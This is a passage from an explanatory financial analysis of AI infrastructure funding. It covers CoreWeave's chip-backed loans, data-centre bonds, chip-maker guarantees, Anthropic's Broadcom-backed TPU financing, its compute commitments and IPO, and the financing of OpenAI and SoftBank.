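The debt exceeds the value of the chips by the most at the end of year two. The lender loses money only if the customer stops paying at about that time and nobody else will rent the servers for enough to cover the loan. By year four the chips are worth more than the debt again.

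A lender that has to sell quickly may get less than the market price. If it gets 20% less, the largest shortfall is $160 million, at the end of year one. Real loans can also be riskier early on than in this example. DDTL 4.0 allows more than a year between the first drawing and the first regular repayment, and during that time the chips lose value while the balance stays the same.

If the loan covers 70% of the cost, the balance stays below the market price throughout. A forced sale at 20% below the market price would still leave a shortfall of at most $28 million. Lending less can therefore protect a lender quite well, provided someone else funds the remaining 30%.

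### The part CoreWeave pays for itself

CoreWeave's newest facility covers at most 70% of equipment spending at each drawing, according to Cape Fear Advisors. CoreWeave has to supply the other 30%, as well as the interest on its own bonds and its overheads. The seven chip loans totaled about $17.6 billion at the end of September, less than two fifths of CoreWeave's debt. Most of the rest is bonds, convertible notes (debt that investors can exchange for shares) and credit from equipment suppliers.

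CoreWeave's debt grew by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Only about $8 billion of that was in the SPVs, while $14.5 billion was notes and convertible notes that CoreWeave sold in its own name. After its bonds fell in October, its finance chief said in November that it did not intend to sell more of this kind of unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. Dina reports that a planned new loan backed by customer contracts may cost 7–7.5%, about half what CoreWeave's junk bonds yield.

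The company expects to replace much of the missing money with payments from customers, including about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits over the following three months. That would help a lot, but customers who pay in advance take over some of the lender's role, and only those with plenty of cash can do it. CoreWeave must also repay about $11 billion of debt in 2027, up from the $6.2 billion due that year as of June. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43–62% of this debt is outside the chip loans and has no customer's account set aside to repay it.

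A good customer contract doesn't fully protect a project from its owner's weak credit. An SPV may have lenders ready to lend $700 million for $1 billion of servers, but it can't buy all of them if CoreWeave can't raise the other $300 million. CoreWeave also guarantees nearly all of the chip loans, and if several customers cut their contracts, those guarantees would all draw on the same cash.

### High-yield bonds for the buildings

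Developers of data centres have a similar problem, and many now solve it with high-yield bonds. White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026) reports that American sales of such bonds for AI infrastructure reached $26.6 billion in the first four months of 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025. One reason is that banks and other project lenders had already lent as much as they could to the leading developers, and this credit rationing pushed borrowers into the bond market.

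Meridian, a joint venture between Fluidstack and a business of the investment firm Coatue, sold $5.7 billion of bonds in April to build two data centres in Indiana. Core Scientific, which began as a bitcoin miner, raised $3.3 billion. Former miners are well suited to this business because they already have sites with large power connections, which can take years to get. But they tend to have weak credit records, since their old income rose and fell with the price of bitcoin.

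An ordinary high-yield bond places few limits on how a company uses its cash, and the company usually repays the whole sum at the end. White & Case describe several differences in the data-centre version:

- **Lockbox:** The tenant pays rent into an account that an independent trustee controls. The trustee sets aside the debt payments before the developer gets any money.
- **Cash sweep:** The developer often has to offer half of its surplus cash to buy back bonds before it pays dividends. If $100 million is left after costs and debt payments, it offers $50 million to bondholders.
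- **Backstop:** In the Meridian deal, Google covers the rent if Fluidstack doesn't pay.

These terms make the bonds more like a chip loan, with a tenant's lease in place of a computing contract. Buildings stay useful longer than chips, so the debt can last longer too. But investors take on construction risk, because many of the sites are unfinished when the bonds are sold. Google's promise to pay rent may not help much if a site is late, since rent normally starts when the developer hands over the building. Orders for the Meridian bonds still came to more than three times the amount on offer.

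### Guarantees from chip makers

Chip makers want their customers to be able to borrow, and some now take on part of the lenders' risk. SemiAnalysis describes a programme in which Nvidia promises a neocloud a minimum income from a set of chips and, in return, gets a share of any income above that minimum. Nvidia also agreed in September 2025 to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through early 2032, in a deal worth $6.3 billion.

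A residual-value guarantee protects the lender against a fall in the chips' price instead of a fall in their rental income. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Nvidia has guaranteed that certain leased chips will keep at least 25% of their original value during the lease, though accounts differ on what the 25% applies to. For the $1 billion of servers in the example, the floor would be $250 million. The chips are still worth $343 million after three years, so Nvidia would owe nothing during the years when the lender has a shortfall. Such a low floor mainly helps if prices collapse or if a large part of the loan is still unpaid near the end.

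Nvidia has made much larger guarantees elsewhere. The one it signed in August covers about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity that the developer SB Energy plans to build for OpenAI, which has no public credit rating. Nvidia could have to pay up to $105 billion, slightly more than its operating cash flow for its 2026 financial year. Broadcom has given a similar backstop for chips that Anthropic leases.

The Federal Reserve links such guarantees to circular financing, in which a supplier helps its customers pay for its own products. Nvidia's promise helps a borrower get a loan, the borrower spends much of the loan on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records a sale. This is not a problem if the final customers pay, but if they don't, Nvidia still bears the risk it took on to make some of its past sales.

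The guarantee should work well if a single borrower fails, because Nvidia can afford to pay and another customer may want the chips. Many failures at once are much more dangerous. Suppose Nvidia guarantees ten borrowers, each with a 5% chance of default in a given year. If the defaults are independent, the chance of three or more in the same year is about 1%. If all ten borrowers depend on the same demand for AI and fail together, there is a 5% chance that Nvidia has to pay on every guarantee at once. The expected number of defaults is half a default a year in both cases, so an estimate based on averages would not show the difference.

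Each payment would probably be larger too. Lenders would be selling chips from ten projects at once, so, as with Meta's guarantee at Hyperion, the asset would be worth least when they made their claims. Cheap used chips would also compete with new ones, so Nvidia's sales would fall at the same time. Chicago Booth makes the same point about Broadcom's guarantee, and compares it with the guarantees that insurers gave on mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

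The damage could still be limited. A data centre with a financially sound tenant can keep paying its debts even if technology shares crash. The article also estimates that specialist computing companies have borrowed only about $35 billion directly against chips and other assets. In its stress test of AI financing as a whole, lenders lose about $60–140 billion. Most of the permanent losses fall first on private-credit funds and similar vehicles, whose investors include pension plans and endowments. Because these loans rarely trade, problems might appear slowly, as failed refinancings and delayed projects.

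## Debt backed by suppliers: Anthropic's computing deals

When Anthropic announced its $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, it had annualised revenue of under $9 billion and no credit rating. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, about $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings. Separate companies owe all of this debt, and Anthropic pays to use their chips and buildings, directly or through Fluidstack. Because it rents so much of its capacity, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

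### $34.5 billion for chips

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. In June 2026, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led a group of lenders, including the investment firm Blackstone and several banks, that committed $34.5 billion to an SPV. The SPV is buying more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and principal on the debt, and the TPU racks serve as collateral if the rent stops.

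The debt comes in three tranches, or slices with different claims on the SPV's money. Epoch AI gives the terms, and the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, which draws on a Bloomberg report, names the buyers:

| Tranche | Size | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Known buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Banks |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Institutions such as Athene, Apollo's insurance business |
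| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | None named |

Tranches A1 and A2 are senior, so their investors get their money back before B investors get anything. Because of Broadcom's backstop, both received private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range. Insurers need safe, predictable income to match what they owe policyholders over many years, so ratings like these give access to a very large pool of money that an unrated AI developer could hardly reach alone.

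Wallstreetcn adds that Atlas SP Partners, another Apollo business, put in $800 million of equity and in effect owns the SPV. Debt therefore supplied almost 98% of the money, whereas lenders to CoreWeave's SPVs finance at most 90% of the equipment, even when the customer is investment grade. Atlas's equity could absorb only a small loss before the B investors started to lose money. The senior lenders have more protection, because B and the equity together make up about 15% of the funding and Broadcom also backs the senior debt.

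The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment they could seize. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Anthropic also has some protection if credit tightens later, because the lenders have already committed the money for racks that will arrive next year. A developer that needed a new loan for each delivery would have to borrow on the terms available at the time.

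### If Anthropic stops paying

A default would unfold roughly like this:

1. Anthropic misses lease payments and fails to make them within a set period.
2. Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold.
3. If there is a sale, the proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 investors.
4. If they are still short, Broadcom pays them the difference, up to its maximum.
5. The B investors share anything that the sale leaves after A1 and A2, and the SPV's owner comes last.

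Suppose Anthropic defaults when the SPV still owes $20 billion on the senior tranches and $3 billion on the B tranche (both figures are invented). If the racks sell for $14 billion, the senior investors receive all of it, Broadcom pays them the remaining $6 billion, and the B investors recover nothing. If the racks sell for $21 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the B investors recover $1 billion.

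At Hyperion, the guarantee comes from Meta, the tenant. Here it comes from the supplier, which covers a default by somebody else.

Broadcom's maximum exposure is $29 billion, according to its quarterly report. The exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent. The maximum is slightly below the $30 billion of senior debt, probably because Anthropic should have paid off some of the debt before the last racks arrive. Broadcom would owe the full $29 billion only if Anthropic defaulted when the exposure was at its peak and the racks were worthless. Broadcom could probably make that payment, though it would hurt. It equals about eight months of the company's operating cash flow, which was $10.5 billion in the quarter to early May.

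How much Broadcom would really pay depends on the price of used TPUs, and there is even less evidence on this than on the price of used Nvidia chips. TPUs probably have fewer potential buyers, because most AI developers have written their software for Nvidia's hardware. Google is an obvious buyer, as it already runs TPUs in its own data centres.

### How much the backstop is worth

The B tranche pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2. Broadcom backs A2 but not B, and A2 is also repaid first. The gap therefore overstates the value of Broadcom's backstop, because investors would have accepted a lower rate on A2 than on B even without it. If they had required 7% on an unbacked A2, for example, repayment order would explain 1.5 points of the gap and the backstop 1.25.

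Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as an upper bound on the backstop's value to investors. On A2's $24 billion, that is at most $660 million a year once the SPV has drawn all the money.

The backstop may have been worth more than that to Anthropic, however. The B investors had to supply only $4.5 billion. To raise all $34.5 billion on Anthropic's credit, the SPV would have needed many more lenders willing to take the same risk, and the last of them might have wanted much more than 8.5%. There might not have been enough lenders at any interest rate, a situation known as credit rationing. The B investors may also benefit from Broadcom's promise, because if Broadcom took over the lease, its rent could help repay them. If they do benefit, 8.5% understates what lenders would charge without Broadcom in the deal.

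A few days before the deal closed, Semafor reported that the rates under discussion were 4.75–5% on the debt Broadcom supported, close to Broadcom's own borrowing costs, and 8.75–9% on the rest. The final rate was higher than reported on the Broadcom-supported A2 debt and lower on the B debt. Lenders may have valued Broadcom's promise less than the bankers had hoped, and trusted Anthropic a little more.

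### $15.2 billion for buildings

Five project companies borrowed the money for the data centres before construction began. Fluidstack rents the finished capacity from them and supplies it to Anthropic, while Google gives conditional support in case Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI lists the sites. The last column divides each project's debt by its capacity:

| Site | Developer | Power for IT equipment | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
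|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
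| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

Epoch AI estimates that data centers generally cost about $14 million per megawatt, excluding IT hardware. At that rate, debt would cover nearly the whole cost at River Bend and Meridian Arc, but only 55–60% at the other three sites. The developer has to fund whatever the debt doesn't cover. Costs vary by site, so the real shares may be quite different.

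Anthropic gets capacity sooner by using several developers at once, because each already had a site with power, permits and a construction pipeline. A delay at one site also leaves the other four unaffected, unless the same problem occurs there too.

### Who bears which risk at Lake Mariner

At Lake Mariner, in New York State, TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, which costs $248 million a year in interest. TeraWulf builds the data centre and hands it over to Fluidstack one building at a time. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building at handover, under a ten-year lease with two options to extend by five years.

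Google's promise for a building takes effect when that building's lease begins. If Fluidstack then misses rent, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf.

| Problem | Who bears it first | Who bears it next |
|---|---|---|
| A building is late or over budget | TeraWulf, which has committed to fund completion | The lenders, if TeraWulf runs out of money |
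| Anthropic stops paying Fluidstack | Fluidstack, which still owes its rent | Google, if Fluidstack defaults |
| Fluidstack stops paying rent | Google, within the limits of its promise | The lenders, who can take the buildings |
| No tenant wants the site after ten years | TeraWulf, as the owner | The lenders, if any debt remains |

During construction, the lenders have a promise from TeraWulf but none from Google. If the whole site were a year late, $248 million of interest would fall due with no rent to pay it. Epoch AI thinks this risk, along with the conditions and limits on Google's support, helps explain the 7.75% rate, which is two points above A2's even though Google is a stronger company than Broadcom. Google supports all the debt at Lake Mariner, so there is no tranche like B to show how much that support reduced the rate.

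Separate lenders finance the chips and the buildings, but neither asset is much use without the other. If a building is late, racks that arrive on time sit idle and lose value. Anthropic rents the chips for five years, while Fluidstack rents the buildings for ten, so somebody will have to finance a second set of chips to keep the buildings in use for the whole term.

Newer leases may widen this gap. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a later TeraWulf lease among the deals around Anthropic. The 20-year lease covers about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028.

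### A platform for 20 gigawatts

The day after signing its backstop, Broadcom (2026) announced a platform with Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028. It named Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers that would use the capacity, and called the $35 billion deal the platform's first tranche.

The 20 gigawatts are a target, and lenders have not committed the money for them. The first deal covered somewhat more than one gigawatt, so it cost at most about $35 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost up to $700 billion, about as much as all the debt tied to advanced computing that the Federal Reserve counted in the first ten months of 2026. If Broadcom backed the same share as in the first deal, it would be guaranteeing nearly $600 billion, while its operating cash flow has recently run at about $42 billion a year.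 Its exposure at any one time would be lower, because deliveries would be spread over more than two years and customers would pay down the early leases. Even so, Broadcom could hardly support 20 gigawatts this way unless the developers' own credit improved or other guarantors joined.

On October 26, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a second deal for Anthropic, for $63 billion in total. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*, had reported in August that Broadcom was in talks with Apollo and Blackstone to raise a similar sum, more than $60 billion of debt, for chips for Anthropic and other customers. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* calls the October deal one of the largest debt deals tied to the AI build-out.

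The October deal works much like the first one. A new SPV buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. First-lien lenders have a claim on the collateral ahead of second-lien lenders, and Broadcom again supports only the first-lien lenders. The announcement does not mention the platform or Apollo, so the deal may be a separate arrangement modeled on the platform.

| | June deal | October deal |
|---|---|---|
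| Size | $34.5 billion of debt | $63 billion |
| Capacity | More than 1 GW | About 1.5 GW |
| Main lenders | Apollo's funds, with Blackstone and banks | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone |
| Broadcom's support | A1 and A2 | An amount equal to the first-lien debt |
| Price without Broadcom's support | 8.5% interest | Total return of more than 10%, as offered |
| First deliveries | Mid-2026 | 2027 |

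The announcement gives no interest rates. The capacity and the 10% come from *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026), published a week before the deal, when the deal's reported size was $60 billion. A total return can include fees and other gains on top of interest, so it isn't quite comparable to the 8.5% on B. The difference of at least 1.5 points still suggests that riskier debt had become more expensive in four months, and Chang links the offer to higher financing costs. But this loan was also much bigger, and Blackstone had already lent to Anthropic's chip SPV in June, so it might well have wanted a higher return for taking on more of the same risk.

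### When the supplier lends the rent

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic itself up to $42 billion to lease Broadcom's chips, according to Anthropic's filing for its share sale (KSL, *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*). The notes carry 9% interest, which compounds instead of being paid in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If the interest compounds once a year, Anthropic will owe about $1.54 billion after five years for each $1 billion it borrows.

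This lets Anthropic use the chips now and pay for them later, out of the revenue it expects them to bring in. Broadcom takes on more risk than it would with a backstop, because it hands over the money at the start.

The $42 billion in notes may overlap with Broadcom's guarantees, so adding the two could count the same exposure twice. If Anthropic uses the notes to pay rent on racks that Broadcom also backs, each payment reduces the SPV's debt and therefore Broadcom's exposure under the backstop. Anthropic's debt to Broadcom grows by the same amount, plus interest. Broadcom would then have at least as much at stake as before, while the SPV's lenders would have less.

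Loans like this also make a record of on-time rent payments less informative. Epoch AI expects the first deals to make later ones easier to judge, and perhaps larger and cheaper, as systems start up and payments arrive. That makes sense when the tenant pays out of its own income, but if the supplier lends the tenant the money, lenders learn mainly that the supplier is still willing to lend.

### Dependence on Broadcom and Google

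Of the nearly $50 billion that Epoch AI traced, only the $4.5 billion in the B tranche came without a promise from Broadcom or Google. Lenders financing the buildings rely mainly on Fluidstack's rent and Google's support. Epoch AI considers the whole build-out a good test of whether investors will lend against an AI company's future growth, because much of the financing came together in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. It concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. But the chip deal closed in June, after annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, and its interest rates were still under discussion that month. The B tranche is therefore good evidence that investors would lend to Anthropic in June 2026, but much weaker evidence that they would have done so in November 2025, when the company announced the plan.

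There is a good case for letting suppliers take this risk. Broadcom knows more than an insurer does about how long its chips will last and who else might want them. Google could move its own work into a data centre that Fluidstack had to give up. At least while computing capacity is scarce, a default would probably cost either company less than it would cost a bank, so they can offer a guarantee more cheaply.

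As with Nvidia's guarantees, the backstop also helps Broadcom sell its own products, so the company has a reason to judge a customer's prospects generously. The Next Web (2026) described the arrangement as a chipmaker underwriting demand for its own chips. According to *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors* (Miller, 2026), the rating agency S&P considered the June deal negative for Broadcom's credit, although the company kept its A- rating.

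The separate companies in these deals protect lenders at one site from construction problems at another, but they offer much less protection if Anthropic fails. Broadcom would then face claims on both chip deals, and its $42 billion of notes could also go unpaid. Fluidstack would owe rent on 1.4 gigawatts of sites after losing its main source of income from them, and its landlords' lenders would turn to Google.

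New deals could also become harder to finance, even if Broadcom and Google paid every claim in full. Lenders accept A2's 5.75% because they trust Broadcom's credit, and the same cash flow supports every backstop Broadcom signs. A large claim or too many backstops could lower Broadcom's rating and make its next backstop worth less to lenders. Trouble at Anthropic could then make it harder for OpenAI to finance its chips through the platform.

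## Share sales, convertible notes and purchase commitments of AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI get most of their compute by committing to years of payments for chips and buildings that other companies own. Those companies borrow against the commitments. Anthropic owes none of the nearly $50 billion of debt that finances its first computing deals, but the lenders expect its payments to cover most of it.

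### How a promise supports other companies' debt

An AI developer may pay little or nothing when it signs a multi-year contract, but the cloud company or landlord can show the contract to lenders immediately. One such commitment can support a chain of loans, as Anthropic's does at Lake Mariner. Hyperscalers need these contracts less because they borrow on the strength of their whole business, but a large order book helps them persuade investors that new data centres will be profitable.

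Anthropic has committed to pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity, even if it doesn't use it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. The money is due only as the capacity arrives, so the cloud companies have to fund construction in the meantime. Anthropic's ability to pay depends on its income and its ability to raise money from investors. If it can't pay, the cloud companies are left with the capacity and any debt they took on to build it.

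### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026 put its future commitments at $895.4 billion, and an amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. Both figures count purchase commitments and leases at face value, including leases that have not started, and nearly all of the money is for compute and infrastructure. The breakdown below comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026):

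| Part of the commitments | Amount | Filing |
|---|---|---|
| Due from October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | November 10 |
| Due from October 2027 to the end of 2030 | $380.9 billion | November 10 |
| Due from 2031, nearly all by 2045 | about $449 billion | November 10 |
| Share of the total that Anthropic may terminate or that depends on conditions | $213.8 billion | November 2 |
| Expected payments with no fixed dollar commitment, outside the total | $150–175 billion | November 2 |

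The first year's payments are slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. After that, they average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the payments would exceed it. But revenue grew by 47% in that quarter, and two more quarters of growth at that rate would raise it to about $147 billion a year.

The $213.8 billion includes both contracts that Anthropic can cancel and contracts that start only once certain conditions are met. The rest of the November 2 total, about three quarters, is in contracts of neither type.

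Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that much of the company's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Usage fees from business customers made up about $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion in first-half revenue. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. It is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, in return for lower prices. For now, long-term debts depend on revenue from customers who are mostly free to leave.

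Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that Anthropic must commit to computing capacity years ahead, when it can only estimate its future sales. It would lose customers to competitors if it arranged too little, and might be unable to pay if it arranged too much. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Even if that estimate is right, there is about a one in ten chance that growth will be lower still. Amodei was speaking before Anthropic signed the two chip deals that Broadcom backs, so this approach may not describe how much the company has committed to since.

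### An operating loss with cash coming in

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Yet its free cash flow turned positive in the third quarter, according to Mills (2026), in *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking*. Both can be true because some of the costs in the operating result used no cash:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount |
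|---|---|
| Operating loss | −$0.57 billion |
| Add back non-cash charges for matching employees' donations | +$2.0 billion |
| Add back share-based pay (implied by the other figures) | about +$1.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | +$2.46 billion |

Free cash flow also depends on when customers pay and when bills fall due, and it subtracts capital expenditure. Anthropic's capital expenditure is low because other companies own most of its chips and buildings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion, although it had an operating loss in those six months too. That figure may define cash flow differently.

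Positive free cash flow is a weaker sign of financial strength for Anthropic than for a hyperscaler that pays for its own data centres, because Anthropic has covered only the bills due so far. Most of the cost of its future capacity is in purchase commitments that have not yet come due.

The largest reason Anthropic gave for its third-quarter operating loss was $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This compute costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic expects to replace it with long-term capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That should improve its profit margin, but it will also leave the company with fewer costs it can cut quickly if sales disappoint. Price cuts and discounts already took about $600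 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

### Convertible notes

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a convertible note, which the investor can later exchange for 10 million shares at $100 each. If the shares rise to $300, the investor's claim is worth $3 billion, and a company that carries the note at market value records a $2 billion loss, though it pays out no cash. When the investor converts, the debt disappears, and the existing owners bear the loss because they own a smaller part of the company.

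If the shares fall to $50 instead, the investor will want the $1 billion back in cash. Convertible notes therefore work like share capital when a company does well and like ordinary debt when it does badly.

EconoTimes reports that $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, mainly because Anthropic had become more valuable. Over the first nine months of 2026, such charges made up $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Mowshowitz treats the notes as if they had already been converted into shares. That seems right for judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills, since investors would be unlikely to ask for their original money back when the shares are worth many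 times more.

### Anthropic's share listing

A company never has to repay money it raises by selling new shares, so share sales suit spending with an uncertain return. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share before listing on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At Epoch AI's price, that sum would buy nearly two gigawatts of finished capacity.

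When it announced the offer, Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70–78 each. The final amount implies about 980 million shares, so both the price and the size of the offer rose. Under the proposed terms, existing shareholders were to sell about 3% of the shares, and Anthropic would receive nothing from those sales. EconoTimes lists a separate $26 billion placement planned alongside the offer.

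The IPO price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), so it raised the $81.3 billion by selling a little over 5% of the company. Anthropic could sell more without the founders losing control, because a special share gives their company 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, however many ordinary shares exist, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

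If Anthropic's growth stopped, its money would last until about late 2030, by a rough calculation. At the third-quarter rate, revenue would be about $68 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, which implies other cash costs of perhaps $18 billion a year. That would leave $50 billion a year for compute, about $20 billion less than the commitments due in the first year and $67 billion less in each year after that. Until late 2030, Anthropic could cover the gap with the proceeds of the listing and the $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit it had at the end of September.

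The calculation assumes that the credit line stays open and that prices hold, and it leaves out the contracts Anthropic could end. Still, it suggests that a stall in sales would not make Anthropic default quickly. A stall would, however, give the company a strong reason to stop signing new contracts. The next data centres would then lack the purchase commitments their lenders want, perhaps years before Anthropic missed a payment.

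### OpenAI and SoftBank

OpenAI's commitments have been larger still. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in November 2025 that they came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two totals cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly. The first averages $175 billion a year and the second about $120 billion, though spending under the longer plan was probably meant to be highest in the later years.

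Much of this capacity belongs to Stargate, a programme of American data centres that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The partners planned to invest $500 billion over four years. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle rents them and installs the chips, and OpenAI pays Oracle for compute. In September 2025, the partners named further sites in Texas, New Mexico and Ohio. Oracle has weaker credit than the other hyperscalers, so its lenders have more reason to worry about whether OpenAI will pay.

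OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Amazon pledged $50 billion of this, part of it conditional, and Nvidia and SoftBank pledged $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell computing to OpenAI, together pledged about two thirds of the round.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, relies heavily on borrowing to pay for its stake in OpenAI. In March 2026 it signed a one-year bridge loan of $40 billion, mainly for that purpose. A bridge loan is meant to last only until the borrower can sell assets or arrange longer-term debt. OpenAI receives SoftBank's money as share capital and doesn't have to repay it, but SoftBank has to repay the banks that financed some of that investment.

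SoftBank has also borrowed against its shares in the chip designer Arm. In an invented example, an investor borrows $10 billion against shares worth $40 billion, and the lender can demand more collateral once the loan exceeds 35% of the shares' value. That happens when the shares have fallen by about 29%, to $28.6 billion. The investor then needs cash or more shares when both are hard to find, and is in a poor position to put new money into an AI developer.

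### Developers inside larger groups

SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, so people who invest in SpaceX for its rockets and satellites also help pay for training compute. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to sell more shares, according to Inquisitr. Lenders can consider the whole group's income, which makes borrowing easier than it would be for a separate AI company, but losses in the AI division also weaken the finances of the rest of the group.

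SpaceX's AI division earns some of its revenue by renting computing capacity to a competitor, Anthropic. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026), so a lender could count on only about three months of payments once notice is given. Anthropic can drop the contract if demand falls, but SpaceX could also take the chips back for its own models. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion.

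Google DeepMind has the simplest arrangement. Its parent company, Alphabet, funds its compute internally, so it doesn't need a landlord to accept its credit or a supplier to guarantee its rent. It still competes for capacity with Google's other businesses, including the cloud business, which has promised a large amount to Anthropic. Alphabet also raises some of its money from investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, and Alphabet's share sales in the second quarter came to slightly more than that.

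### Suppliers that fund their customers

Guarantees like Nvidia's are one form of circular financing. A supplier can also buy shares in its customer, as in this invented example:

1. A chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer.
2. The developer commits to buy $30 billion of chips from it over three years.
3. In the first year, the developer uses the $10 billion to buy chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of gross profit.
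4. The developer needs another $20 billion for the second and third years, from customers, lenders or other investors.

After the first year, the chip maker has $4 billion less cash than it started with and holds shares it bought for $10 billion. If the developer finds enough customers, the chip maker collects the other $20 billion and the shares may gain value. If the developer fails, the shares are worthless and the chip maker loses the $20 billion of orders. A cloud company that borrowed against the developer's commitments would also struggle to repay its lenders.

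According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. Amazon also provides a credit line that becomes available as it delivers computing capacity. Anthropic has promised Amazon $110.0 billion. Amazon's investment would cover only about 12% of that even if it used the full option, so the rest has to come from elsewhere.

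Much of Anthropic's money comes from customers rather than investors. In the first nine months of 2026, it earned $26.3 billion from usage fees and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, EconoTimes reports. That is about four times what Amazon paid for Anthropic's convertible notes over three years. Some of these customers are probably start-ups spending their own investors' money on AI, so part of the revenue still depends on enthusiasm for the technology. But such spending is unlikely to account for most of the $33 billion.

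These deals arguably also align incentives. A supplier that owns part of its customer has a reason to deliver on time and keep prices affordable, and a credit line that becomes available with each delivery provides money when the bills start to arrive. Most of the shares that Anthropic's business partners hold carry no votes, which limits the partners' power to steer the company towards their own products.

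The defence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because suppliers pledged so much of OpenAI's March funding round. In both cases, a bank that lends to a supplier should ask how much of the supplier's order book depends on customers the supplier helps to fund.

### When share prices fall

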